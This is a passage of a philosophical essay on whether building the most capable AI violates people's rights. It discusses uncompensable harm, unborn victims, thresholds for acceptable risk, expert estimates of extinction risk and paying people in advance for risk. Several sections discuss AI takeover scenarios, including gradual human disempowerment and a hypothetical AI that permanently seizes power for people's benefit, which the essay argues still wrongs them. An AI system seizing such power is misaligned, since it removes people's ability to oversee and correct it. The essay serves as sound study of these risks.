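If Gaus is right, no payment fully makes up for any wrongful act, even the theft of an old car, so his argument cannot show what is special about extinction. P2 requires a loss too great to repay, and Gaus accepts that some losses are. Loren Lomasky, another contributor to the volume, gives the example of an athlete paralysed in a car accident. Gaus agrees that nothing could compensate him, because he has no other goal for which he would have given up the use of his body. Gaus denies that most losses are like this, since athletes regularly trade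 some training for other things they want.

### One death and eight billion deaths

After a wrongful death, a court may order the killer to pay the victim's family. The money compensates them for their own losses, such as the victim's income and company, but the victim receives nothing. In this respect, extinction would do the same uncompensable harm to eight billion people. P2 is therefore true, but a single road death cannot be compensated either, so P2 alone cannot explain why developers should stop when drivers need not.

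Courts have reasons to award money even for losses that money cannot repair. They sometimes award damages for the lost pleasures of life to people with brain injuries so severe that they do not know what they have lost. Goodin explains this as a way to prevent harm, because if such victims received nothing, injuring someone terribly would be cheaper than injuring them slightly. Damages for a death can also support the victim's children and publicly acknowledge that the killer did wrong. After extinction, there would be no children left to support and no public to hear the acknowledgment.

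Extinction may also differ in kind because people care about what happens after they die. A father might take a dangerous job because his employer promises to pay his children $1 million if he is killed. If he dies and the employer pays, he gets part of what he wanted, even though he never knows it. Extinction would kill his children and end everything else he might have hoped would outlast him, such as his church, his language or his unfinished research, so nobody could offer him even a partial substitute.

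This argument assumes that events after people die can be good or bad for them, and philosophers disagree about that. Someone who rejects this assumption could still say that extinction is worse than one killing because it has more victims and leaves no one to help the bereaved or punish the killer. But they would have to accept that each victim suffers the same uncompensable harm as the victim of an ordinary killing.

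A payment after a death may do some good, but it does not follow that the payment makes the death acceptable. Goodin thinks it is right to give £100,000 to the widow of a soldier killed by snipers. Using that figure beforehand to decide whether flak jackets were worth buying would be quite another thing. The payment is the best anyone can do once the soldier is dead, but it does not justify the army in letting him die.

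### People who will never be born

Extinction would also prevent the birth of everyone who would have lived later. If 100 million people were born each year for another 10,000 years, that would be a trillion people, or 125 for each person alive now. If they count as victims, they would make up nearly all the victims of extinction.

The philosophers Johann Frick and Elizabeth Finneron-Burns deny that people who are never born are victims. Beard and Kaczmarek (2020), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, trace this view to T. M. Scanlon. It holds that people cannot have an interest in being brought into existence, so nobody loses anything by never being born. Common moral judgments seem to support this. When a couple decide against having a third child, few people think the couple have wronged the child they might have had, or owe it anything.

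Frick and Finneron-Burns still think that causing extinction would be wrong. Finneron-Burns relies on contractualism, Scanlon's theory that an act is wrong if every principle allowing it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. Only objections that individuals can make on their own behalf count. This rules out the loss of future births and the loss of civilization, because neither is any particular person's complaint. It leaves the pain, early death and psychological distress of people who exist. On this view, if everyone freely stopped having children and nobody suffered as a result, extinction would wrong no one.

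Frick holds that humanity is valuable for its own sake, so people have a reason to preserve it, as they do a great painting or an endangered species. It is less clear what they should preserve. According to *‘Humanity’*, a paper on the value and extinction of the human race, philosophers use the word in many ways and have not agreed on its meaning. Someone who applied the word to any beings that carry on human culture might even deny that humanity would end if AI systems replaced people.

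Finneron-Burns's account fits the argument from uncompensable harm well, since the people with complaints are alive and have rights that an act can violate. Frick's account does not fit it. On his account, extinction is bad because something valuable disappears, which is not a loss to anyone in particular, so there is no one to compensate. That may be a good reason to forbid dangerous AI development, but it has nothing to do with boundary crossings.

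Beard and Kaczmarek think that both philosophers dismiss future people too quickly. They argue that nothing in either theory stops possible people from having a claim to exist. They draw on the British philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that causing someone to exist can benefit that person, even though they would not have been worse off otherwise. If he was right, preventing a good life withholds a benefit from someone. The couple with two children would also be withholding a benefit, which many people will find hard to believe. A defender could reply that such claims are weak, so the parents' freedom to choose easily outweighs one of them, but a company's interest in building a product might not outweigh a trillion.

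P2 does not depend on who is right, because extinction would kill eight billion people whose claims nobody disputes. The disagreement matters more for payment in advance. If the unborn count, a company that somehow paid every living person would have paid fewer than 1 in 100 of the victims. The dead may have claims as well. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns is studying whether living people have an obligation to their ancestors to preserve the species, according to her Western University page.

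### Losing control and staying alive

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment more precisely. It occurs only if people have lost the practical ability to shape and challenge important decisions and to change the arrangements that govern AI, and have no realistic way to regain that ability. Relying on AI systems or temporarily handing decisions over to them is not enough.

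If people could force whoever held power to compensate them, they would still have influence, and their disempowerment would not be permanent. Permanently disempowered people therefore cannot, by definition, enforce compensation, though those in power might choose to pay it. P2 is true of permanent disempowerment only if no voluntary payment could fully compensate for it.

Whether disempowerment can be compensated depends partly on what kind it is. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose control without any AI system trying to seize it. They think that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people to run. For over a century, about 60% of American economic output has gone to pay for labour. Workers spend that money, so companies have to make things that people want. Governments need people as taxpayers,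 soldiers, police and officials, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI systems do this work better and more cheaply, companies and governments that keep humans in charge will lose out to those that do not.

Using one institution to repair another may be difficult. For example, a government could tax AI companies and share the money among its citizens. But citizens who lived on these payments would no longer have the influence they had as taxpayers, and the government would have power over their income.

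Kulveit and colleagues distinguish absolute from relative disempowerment. Under absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet their basic needs even as the economy booms, so the harm is plainly uncompensated. Under relative disempowerment, people may live comfortably on shares, government payments or a basic income, but they no longer have much influence over the economy or the state. Kulveit and colleagues consider this an enormous loss too, even if quality of life never falls below today's.

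*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios, including this one, for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled, people might have time to recover their influence. That is a reason to doubt that permanent disempowerment will happen, so it bears on P3, but it does not show that anyone could compensate for the disempowerment if it did happen.

A gradual loss is hard to measure. After a coup, people can compare their lives before and after. If human influence declined over forty years, while incomes and medicine also changed, nobody could say when the loss happened or what life would have been like without it. There may also be no single wrongdoer, because thousands of companies and governments would each have made small decisions that seemed sensible.

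Even the victims' preferences may become an unreliable guide to adequate compensation. Kulveit and colleagues note that culture shapes what people want, and they expect AI systems to produce more and more of that culture. People who grow up with news, entertainment and companions supplied by AI may come to want whatever the systems provide. If 95% of them said they were content, that would not be good evidence that the payment was adequate. Nozick left open the question of when to measure preferences. The answer may slightly change the payment owed for a broken arm, but here it could determine whether people have a complaint at all.

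People born after the change pose another problem. A woman born in 2090 might exist only because an AI system sent her parents to work in the same city, where they met. Nozick's test compares her life with the life she would have had if humans had kept control, but in that case she would never have been born. The test therefore implies that she cannot be worse off and is owed nothing, although she will never have any say in how her society works.

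James Fishkin, who also contributed to Chapman's volume, calls a claim "identity-specific" when it compares the same person in two situations, as Nozick's test does. An "identity-independent" claim compares whoever lives in one situation with whoever lives in the other. This would let the woman complain that people in 2090 are worse off than people could have been, but it ignores which individuals gain and lose, the fault Nozick finds in utilitarianism. Fishkin ends by suggesting some form of compensation for groups may be worth considering. A group can outlive its members, and it can have governed itself before any of its present members were born. But someone would have to accept the payment on the group's behalf, and a disempowered humanity might have no institution with the standing to do so.

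### Rule by a benevolent AI

Suppose an AI system permanently takes power but cures most diseases, ends war and gives everyone the equivalent of $200,000 a year. Nobody can vote it out or change its policies. A nurse who works nights, worries about her rent and never votes might well prefer this world to ours. If so, the system has more than compensated her by the indifference test. Someone living under a brutal dictatorship has even more reason to prefer it, because he has no political power to lose. People who do have power may not deserve compensation for all the power they lose. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) discusses the view that control over oneself is usually good but control over others, as in slavery, is not.

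Other people would refuse the exchange at any price. P1 requires a developer to compensate all the victims, so in principle one such person would make P2 true. If 8% of the world's population felt about self-government as those residents felt about their homes, 640 million people would refuse. But this defence of P2 is weak, because a few people who refuse any price could block an airport in the same way. P2 would be more convincing if there were reasons to think even the nurse's payment falls short.

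One reason a harm can be impossible to compensate is that no one can enforce the compensation. The nurse would be happy with $200,000 a year for life, but she will get it only for as long as the system keeps paying. If there is a 2% chance each year that the payments will stop, they have only about a 36% chance of lasting fifty years and a 13% chance of lasting a century. If they stop, she cannot sue anyone or vote for a different policy.

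Governments of oil-rich countries can ignore their citizens because they depend more on oil revenue than on taxes. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that governments funded by AI would similarly lose their incentive to look after people, and urges them to tax AI before that happens. The paper also claims, wrongly, that most citizens of oil states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Both governments have long spent oil money on their citizens' health care, schooling and jobs, which suggests that people with little political power can receive generous support for decades. But those governments still need soldiers and police and have to worry about revolts. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI would remove these remaining reasons to be generous, since automated surveillance and security forces could stop a protest before it grew.

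People might be safer if they owned shares in the AI economy, because they would have a right to the income. But someone also has to enforce property rights. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which was in a strong position at the start of the industrial revolution and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

The objection about enforcement has limits. Pensions depend on future governments too, and court orders depend on officials being willing to enforce them. If engineers could build a system that was certain to keep paying, and people had good reason to trust it, the nurse might not care that she could not sue. The objection would then depend on how reliable such a system could be. Some philosophers would object even to a perfectly reliable system. Philip Pettit argues that a slave whose kind master never interferes with him is still unfree, because the master could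 interfere whenever he liked.

Self-government may also have no substitute. In Goodin's terms, money and medicine would be ends-displacing compensation for people who wanted to run their own affairs. *The Irreplaceability of Place* makes a similar argument about residents of small island states who lose their homeland. Because a homeland has historical, personal and sacred value, means-replacing compensation fails, and offering other ends also fails and may sometimes add to the harm. Self-government is also shared by a community, so no member can buy a replacement. The comparison is imperfect because everyone lives somewhere, while many people take no part in politics and might not miss self-government.

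Kulveit and colleagues offer another comparison. Many Indigenous peoples in North America now make more elaborate traditional art than before and share it more widely, but their cultures are marginal within modern states. It is hard to argue that better materials and a larger audience make up for the loss of independence.

People who value self-government care about more than their own small share of influence. They also want to live in a society that can notice and correct its mistakes, and if that ability disappears, each of them loses all of it. A critic might reply that ordinary citizens have almost no influence to lose, since one vote among 100 million rarely changes anything, but this counts only part of the loss.

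Suppose, however, that everyone prefers the system's rule, for good reasons, and that it never lets them down. Gaus describes a similar case on a small scale. A colleague keeps barging into your house in the evening although you have asked her not to. One night she interrupts a tedious tutorial that you had promised to give, and you are delighted when the student leaves. She owes you no compensation, because she has done you a favour, but Gaus thinks she has still wronged you by overriding your decision without justification. An AI system that took power for people's own good would wrong them in the same way. It would not have left them with an uncompensated loss, though, so P2 would be false in this case. Anyone who condemned the takeover would have to object that nobody had agreed to it.

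## How much risk is enough to violate a right

According to P3, building the most capable AI imposes a "large enough" risk of catastrophe. Without those words, the argument would justify prohibiting flying, driving and chemistry as well as AI development, since each carries some risk of a death that nobody can compensate. Someone who wants to stop AI companies but not airlines has to explain why only the AI risk is large enough.

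### Probability times harm

Nozick asks how small a chance of violating someone's rights can be and still violate them. A single cutoff for every kind of harm seems crude, since a 1 in 100 chance of a bruise matters much less than a 1 in 100 chance of death. He therefore considers a rule whose cutoff falls as the harm grows. An act violates a person's rights if the probability of harm (p) times the size of the harm to that person (H) reaches a fixed value (V), the same for all acts:

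p × H ≥ V

Suppose V is $100. A builder who exposes a passer-by to a 1 in 10 chance of a $2,000 broken arm violates her rights, because the expected harm is $200, which is more than V. If he puts up a fence that cuts the chance to 1 in 100, the expected harm is $20 and he does not violate her rights.

V is hard to choose. The obvious candidate is the smallest harm that violates a right when it is certain to happen. But Nozick's natural-rights tradition holds that stealing even a penny or a pin violates the owner's rights, so V could be no more than a penny. If a death counts as a $10 million loss, a 1 in a billion chance of killing someone is an expected loss of a penny, and hardly anyone would be permitted to drive past a pedestrian. Raising V to $100 would permit driving, but also stealing $99.

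One could keep V at $100 for risks and still forbid every certain theft. Then a thief who is certain to get away with $99 violates the owner's rights, but a thief who tries to take the same amount with a 1% chance of failing does not. Nozick finds it hard to imagine a principled way for his tradition to draw the line. He admits that this leaves a theory built on boundaries with no way to locate them in risky cases.

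Treating extinction as an infinite harm, on the grounds that no sum could make up for it, avoids the need to choose V but creates a worse problem. Infinity times any probability above zero is infinity, so the expected harm exceeds V whatever V is, and a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction violates everyone's rights just as a 50% chance would. This rule forbids AI development. But a vaccine laboratory also has some minute chance of releasing a germ that kills everyone, and enforcing a ban on AI has some minute chance of starting a nuclear war that does the same. Nobody can show that either chance is exactly zero, so the rule forbids running the laboratory and enforcing the ban too.

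But a harm can be uncompensable without being infinite, since P2 requires only that nobody can compensate for the loss afterwards. Goodin's doubts about infinite value apply here too. A defender of P3 can therefore treat H as very large but finite, and then p × H will fall below V if p is small enough.

Nozick's H is the harm to one person, which gives the defender a better answer about drivers. Suppose a driver has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing somebody in a town of 100,000 people. Each resident then faces a 1 in 10 billion chance of being killed by him. A company that runs a 1 in 1,000 chance of human extinction exposes each resident to a 1 in 1,000 chance of death, which is ten million times as high. A threshold anywhere between these two risks would permit the driver and stop the company. Its exact position would be arbitrary, but so is the exact position of a speed limit,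 and there is still a difference between driving at 30 and at 150 miles an hour.

The number of people who would die doesn't affect this answer, because each resident has the same complaint whether the company endangers only her or everyone on Earth. The answer does assume that the company's risk is about 1 in 1,000, which is a question of fact.

### Ten projects that each pass

The simplest rule is a cutoff below which a risk counts as negligible. Suppose a society sets it at a 1% chance of extinction, which is lenient, since a 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Ten companies each run a project with a 0.5% chance of causing extinction, and each project passes. If the risks are independent, the chance that all ten end safely is 0.995^10, or about 95.1%. The chance that at least one causes extinction is therefore about 4.9%, well above the cutoff.

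| Number of projects | Total risk at 0.5% each | Total risk at 0.1% each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| 50 | 22% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 39% | 9.5% |

A single company could exploit the same weakness by dividing one dangerous project into ten stages and submitting each for approval separately.

The figures change if the risks are linked. If all ten companies use the same training method, and the method is either safe or unsafe for everyone, the projects will tend to fail together and the total risk could be as low as 0.5%. If competition leads the companies to skip tests, each project becomes more dangerous and the total could be well above 4.9%.

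In Nozick's similar case of a hundred factories, closing one would barely reduce anybody's fear. But stopping one of the ten AI projects cuts the total risk from 4.9% to 4.4%, nearly all of that project's own contribution. So a company can't excuse itself by saying that its project makes no difference, unless a rival would take its place. That possibility is more an objection to a ban than to P3.

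A society could instead cap the total risk at 1%. Two projects at 0.5% each would fit under the cap and a third would not, even though the third company is doing the same thing as the other two. If places go to whoever starts earliest, the cap rewards haste, which is bad in this industry. If all ten companies get equal shares, each may run a risk of about 0.1%, and an eleventh could join only if the others gave up part of theirs. Somebody has to assign the shares, but nobody has the standing to do so in the world Nozick describes.

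Rabinowitz (1978), in *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, blamed this difficulty on how Nozick frames the question. Nozick assumes that any principle about risk must be one that a person acting alone would be entitled to enforce, so he treats each risky act as an isolated event in which one person endangers another. In ordinary life, a person bears risks from many people at once and creates risks for others. Rabinowitz proposed starting with the result that people in an area want, then writing public rules that share out permission to take risks. Special principles, perhaps democratic ones, would determine who writes the rules.

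Rabinowitz's approach handles the ten projects better than a cutoff does, because whether a 0.5% project is permissible can depend on how many others are already running. It is less useful for arguing that AI developers are violating rights now, because the relevant area would be the whole world and no authority has allocated a worldwide allowance of extinction risk. Until one does, the approach is more useful for deciding what governments should set up than for judging which company has taken more than its share.

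### Lowering the bar

A 1% cutoff may be far too high. Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Huw Price, a philosopher and former director of a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, was replying to the editors of *Nature*, who had told readers to stop talking about an AI doomsday and attend to present harms. He objected that the editors had dismissed a possible disaster without asking how sure they needed to be, though he did not claim that doomsday was likely.

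Other institutions already adjust their standards in this way. Emergency rooms test many patients for heart attacks who turn out to be fine, because missing a real one is much worse than a false alarm. NASA got the adjustment wrong with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. NASA managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers told the physicist Richard Feynman that the real risk was about 1 in 100.

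Price suggests using commercial aviation to set a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the human species. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, there is roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights. Even a hundred AI projects at 1 in 10 million each would produce a total risk of only about 1 in 100,000. But the limit may be too lenient, because airline passengers choose to fly, whereas people have not chosen to bear the risks of AI development.

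The limit on acceptable risk could also be set too low. If it fell in exact proportion as the number of deaths rose, the limit for extinction would be about 50 million times lower than for a flight with 150 people, or around 1 in 500 trillion. Nobody could show that an AI project or a vaccine laboratory was that safe. Strict proportionality would have almost the same effect as treating the harm as infinite, and Price does not ask for it.

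His principle concerns when people may ignore a risk, not when they may take one. A doctor who takes chest pain seriously orders tests, but she doesn't operate on every patient who has it. Similarly, a low bar alone would require AI developers to investigate, report and reduce the danger. P1 adds the step from there to a prohibition. If P1 applies to every risk too large to ignore, a developer whose project is above the bar must be able to compensate people, and according to P2 nobody can do so afterwards. On this reading, "large enough" in P3 means "too large to ignore", and the bar does not have to mark the exact point at which a risk becomes intolerable.

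### Shared risks and worthwhile risks

Nozick suspected that looking for a cutoff probability is the wrong approach, because probability runs smoothly from 0 to 1 and any line in between will look arbitrary. A better theory might classify risky acts by some other feature, so it could permit one act while forbidding another with a lower expected harm. He knew of no satisfactory theory of this kind, but Fried's pool and the contrast between railways and Russian roulette suggest one.

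Fried's risk pool covers risks that people impose on each other, as drivers do. AI development seems to fall outside it because developers endanger other people who don't endanger them in return.

But the pool of risks does not have to balance within a single activity. A man who never flies bears some risk from aircraft overhead, and he may expose his neighbours to smoke from his wood stove. A developer could say that AI is one more activity in the pool, and that its users take part in it as passengers take part in flying. This reply is stronger than it looks, because the risk each person imposes depends on how many people share responsibility for it. Suppose road accidents kill 1 person in 100 over a lifetime, so that each person accounts on average for 0.01 deaths. A 1 in 1,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people means 8 million expected deaths. Divided among a company's 1,000 employees,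 that is 8,000 each, far beyond a normal risk. Divided among a billion users, it is 0.008 each, slightly less than for driving.

The calculation depends on who counts as imposing the risk, and it seems better to count employees than users. Users do not decide how a company trains its systems, and most could not find out. Counting users also leaves out seven billion people, including infants and villagers without electricity, who bear the danger but have none of the freedom. Nozick raised the same objection on behalf of children killed by cars. Even dividing the risk among users works only if the total risk is small. At a 10% chance of extinction, each of the billion users would account for 0.8 expected deaths, eighty times as many as a driver.

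Nozick's contrast between railways and Russian roulette depends on the value of each activity, since the odds of harm may be the same. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has accused the AI industry of "playing Russian roulette with humanity", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. The comparison fits the odds he fears but not the industry's purpose. Someone who plays roulette on strangers gains at most a thrill, whereas AI companies hope to cure diseases. Their work is therefore what Rabinowitz calls a "non-aggressive" risky act, one that people do for legitimate purposes although it endangers others. If an activity's value decides whether its risks are permissible, developers have a strong case.

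A rights theorist cannot, however, let an activity's value alone decide whether its risks are permissible. A society that permits any risk whose total benefits exceed its total harms is again counting gains and losses regardless of who bears them, which side constraints were supposed to prevent. Value works better as a minimum requirement, so that pointless risks are forbidden and worthwhile ones must still meet other conditions. The people beside a railway belong to the society that decided to build it, whereas most of the people an AI company endangers live in other countries and have no say in what the company's government allows.

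### Libertarians who do not count risks

Some libertarians reject P3 because they do not think that a chance of disaster can violate a right. In *The Ethics of Liberty*, the economist Murray Rothbard argued that people may use force only against threats that are "palpable, immediate, and direct" and shown in an overt act. He warned that if "vague and future" threats count, people can excuse any tyranny. Walter Block, an economist in the same tradition, holds that flying aircraft over someone's house violates no rights and that nuclear power is legitimate despite its risks. By these standards, a company training an AI model has not begun to attack anyone, and extinction is a vague and future threat.

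Rothbard's standard has some merit. Governments have often used remote dangers to justify censorship and detention, and the standard would protect Nozick's harmless epileptic, who loses his licence because of an accident that never happens.

The philosopher Matt Zwolinski criticizes the underlying principle, which forbids initiating aggression, as all-or-nothing about risk because it does not specify how much risk amounts to aggression. If any risk is enough, nobody may drive, but if no risk is enough, the man in the *Reason* review may run his machine, which could destroy the neighbourhood, until it explodes. One libertarian replied that pointing a pistol at someone is aggression because it is a direct threat, but that creating a risk of accident is not aggression, and that people who worry about falling aircraft can move somewhere safer.

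That advice assumes there is somewhere safer to go, but nobody can move away from extinction. The distinction between threats and accidents is also hard to maintain when harm is very likely. If the machine had a 99% chance of exploding tonight, almost everyone would let the neighbours switch it off, even though its owner threatens nobody. Rothbard might agree, because he could call such a danger palpable and immediate. But then probability matters in his view, and he too has to say how much risk is enough.

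Block himself thinks that private individuals may not own nuclear weapons, even though a bomb in a cellar has not attacked anyone. One natural explanation is that the bomb could do enormous harm. If that is right, the scale of possible harm also matters for AI.

Rothbard's advice to wait for an overt act makes the most sense when courts can put things right afterwards. If someone's fence looks likely to fall on your greenhouse and you wait, you lose at worst a greenhouse, and he can pay for that. If P2 is true, nobody can repair the harm from waiting too long to prevent an AI disaster. People who have to put up with vague threats of such a disaster therefore lose their main consolation, the prospect of compensation, though this does not prove that the threats violate their rights.

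### Estimates of the probability

The best-known figures come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It published its fourth survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, using responses from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, AI Impacts used 19,874 email addresses to invite people who had published in 2023 at any of six leading venues. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake.

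The main question was how likely it is that future AI advances will cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. The average was higher, at 18.3%, because some respondents gave very high figures. That is slightly above the one-in-six chance of firing the bullet in a six-chamber revolver. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

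These figures are opinions about something that has never happened, from the tenth of researchers who chose to reply. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the previous survey because he thought many of its questions presupposed that AI threatens our existence. If many sceptics did the same, the figures are too high. However, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field, which would make the figures too low. AI Impacts argues in its *FAQ* on the survey that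 misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the method is.

Wording also affects researchers' answers. In the 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on how AI Impacts asked. Wording had an even larger effect on predictions about work in the latest survey. Researchers gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation, the date moved to 2098. Portfolio also mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. This is consistent with a median of 10%, since a person can take a danger seriously and still worry more about something else.

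Estimates of the risk may depend most on who gives them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how people at a Harvard event on the subject answered nearly the same question. Their average answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers in 2023, but they had chosen to attend and picked from ranges instead of writing a number. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), chatbot-style AI models answered the AI Impacts question. Their 10% matches the human median, but these models learn from what people have written, perhaps including reports of these surveys, so their answer is hardly independent evidence.

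Some experts give similar figures for different events. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). This is a much stronger claim than the median researcher's, because it has a deadline and leaves out disempowerment. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that 10% within a decade was not unreasonable, but added that nobody knows how to estimate it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. But on its scale, a disaster with a million deaths could still count as "severe", so "catastrophic" covers events far smaller than extinction. The study describes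 its figures as beliefs, not calibrated frequencies.

Official documents do not remove the uncertainty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chairs, synthesizes existing research, so any doubts about that research also apply to the report. AI companies also publish their own assessments, such as Anthropic's Risk Reports of February and August 2026, both cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). These assessments are worth reading because a developer can draw on internal tests that outsiders never see, but the developer is judging its own systems, and those are only part of the danger.

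P3 concerns the risk that developers impose by building the most capable AI, but the researchers in every survey were estimating the risk from all future AI advances by everyone. If fifty equally dangerous projects together produced a 10% risk, each would contribute about 0.2%. Part of the total would come from terrorists or governments misusing AI, and a developer might say that in those cases somebody else crosses the boundary. This reply has limits, since a person who leaves a loaded gun in a playground bears some responsibility for what follows. Still, only part of the 10% counts against any one developer.

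### When nobody agrees on the number

A government that wanted to apply a cutoff might try to combine the experts' figures into one. Suppose nine experts put the risk at 1 in 10,000 and a tenth puts it at 20%. The ordinary average is about 2%, twice a 1% cutoff. Forecasters sometimes use the geometric mean instead, multiplying the ten figures together and taking the tenth root. That gives about 0.02%, nearly fifty times below the cutoff. The results differ only because the ordinary average gives the one alarmed expert much more influence than the geometric mean does.

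Under Price's bar, the government's choice of method doesn't matter, because even a risk of 0.02% is about 2,000 times higher than 1 in 10 million. Someone who gives the worried researchers' 10% estimate only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right should still put the risk at 1 in 10,000 or more, a thousand times the bar. If that risk is divided among fifty projects, each one is still at about twenty times the bar. So the disagreement among experts matters a great deal if the line is near 1% and very little if it is near the aviation figure. People who dispute P3 by pointing to the spread of estimates are assuming, often without saying so, that the line is high.

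If the bar for risk were so low that one person's sincere worry met it, that person could stop a new bridge or a chess tournament by claiming a small chance that it would end the world. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, thinks something like this is happening with AI. She says in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be open to disproof, or they resemble religious arguments. Eric Xing, a machine learning professor who also has a doctorate in microbiology, doubts that a virus designed by AI could cause extinction. He compares assembling one to building with Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece ruins the whole model.

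Khlaaf's demand is reasonable, but it applies to both sides, since no experiment could show that the chance of extinction is 10% or that it is 1 in 10 million. Xing's objection is more useful because it addresses a mechanism that people can study. If every proposed mechanism failed in this way, the estimates ought to fall. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and considers everyone's death the most likely outcome, replies that a self-improving AI might create its own organisms in an automated laboratory. AI differs from the chess tournament in that people can describe routes to disaster in enough detail to argue about them, and many of those who worry know the technology well. This is a low standard of evidence, but baseless fears would not meet it.

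Agreeing on the probability of catastrophe would not settle what to do. In the AI Impacts survey, 34% of researchers were most optimistic about a faster pace of development over the next five years, 34% about a slower one, and 29% about the current pace. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. Some researchers who see a 10% chance of catastrophe presumably think the benefits are worth it. For them the dispute is over P1, and whether anyone may take that chance on behalf of people who have not agreed to it and cannot be compensated.

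A rule about risk also has to specify whose estimate counts. If the developer's own estimate counted, the most careless companies would have the most freedom, since they would be the least likely to notice a danger. Courts avoid this by asking what a reasonable person would have foreseen, and a similar standard seems right here. A developer who believes there is a 10% chance that its system will kill everyone cannot then defend itself by pointing to experts who disagree. A developer who honestly believes the chance is one in a billion may deserve less blame, but its honesty does not make anyone safer, and the people it puts at risk do not have to accept its estimate.

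## Paying people in advance for the risk

According to P4, AI developers do not and could not pay people in advance for the risk they impose on them. The first claim is undisputed, since no company has paid everyone on Earth. The second is less obvious, because a payment made before the risk can satisfy someone who is alive and knows the odds, even though money cannot compensate the dead. If developers could pay everyone in this way, P1 would permit development even though P2 is true.

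### Selling the right to a death payment

Nozick shows how payment after a death could benefit people while they are still alive. Suppose the law requires anyone who causes a death to pay a fixed sum to the victim's estate. The money would go to relatives or a favourite charity, and the victim would get nothing from it unless they had sold the right to it beforehand. A company would buy these rights from many people and collect whenever a seller was killed.

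Suppose a factory exposes each of 100,000 neighbours to a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, and the law sets compensation at $1 million per death. Each neighbour's right to that compensation is worth $100 on average. A buyer has to cover its costs and wait for its money, so it might offer $95 for each right. It would spend $9.5 million and expect to collect $10 million from ten deaths, and every neighbour would have $95 to spend while alive.

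Nozick accepts that this does not fully compensate the ten who die, since each received $95, while the other 99,990 are paid for a harm they do not suffer. But nobody knows beforehand which group he will be in, and Nozick thinks each person might find the arrangement reasonably satisfactory. He also notes that people would have a financial reason to raise the official value of their own lives, because the right would then sell for more.

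The scheme fails for extinction because a right to $1 million in that event would come due only when the buyer, the developer who owed the money and any judge who could order payment were all dead. Nobody would pay anything for such a right, whether the chance of extinction were one in a billion or one in two, and raising the payment to $1 billion would not help. The market would also give no warning. The factory's neighbours could infer from a rising price that buyers thought the factory was becoming more dangerous, but the price of an extinction claim would stay at zero whatever buyers believed.

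A catastrophe short of extinction would leave some buyers alive to claim payment, but it would bankrupt the developer. If an AI system killed a billion people, the developer would owe $1 quadrillion at $1 million per death. With $100 billion in assets, it could pay only $100 per death, so a right to payment in a disaster with a 1% chance of happening would be worth at most $1 beforehand. After permanent disempowerment, buyers could collect only if whoever held power let them.

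### Apocalypse insurance

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has proposed charging AI developers now for the risk of killing people, rather than after the deaths. He calls this "apocalypse insurance" and defends it from libertarian premises. If a neighbour's factory covers your house in lead dust, even someone who dislikes regulation can insist that the owner pay for the damage. A large enough bill will probably make the owner contain the dust or use another metal.

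People buy liability insurance because they could cause more damage than they can pay for. Soares imagines 100 equally rich people who each have a 1% chance of causing damage that would cost ten times what they own. On average, one of them will cause it, so if each puts a tenth of their wealth into a pool, the pool will cover the loss on average, and all of them can take a risk that none could cover alone. People who take such risks without insurance keep the gains if things go well but leave others with the losses if they don't, which Soares regards as a form of theft.

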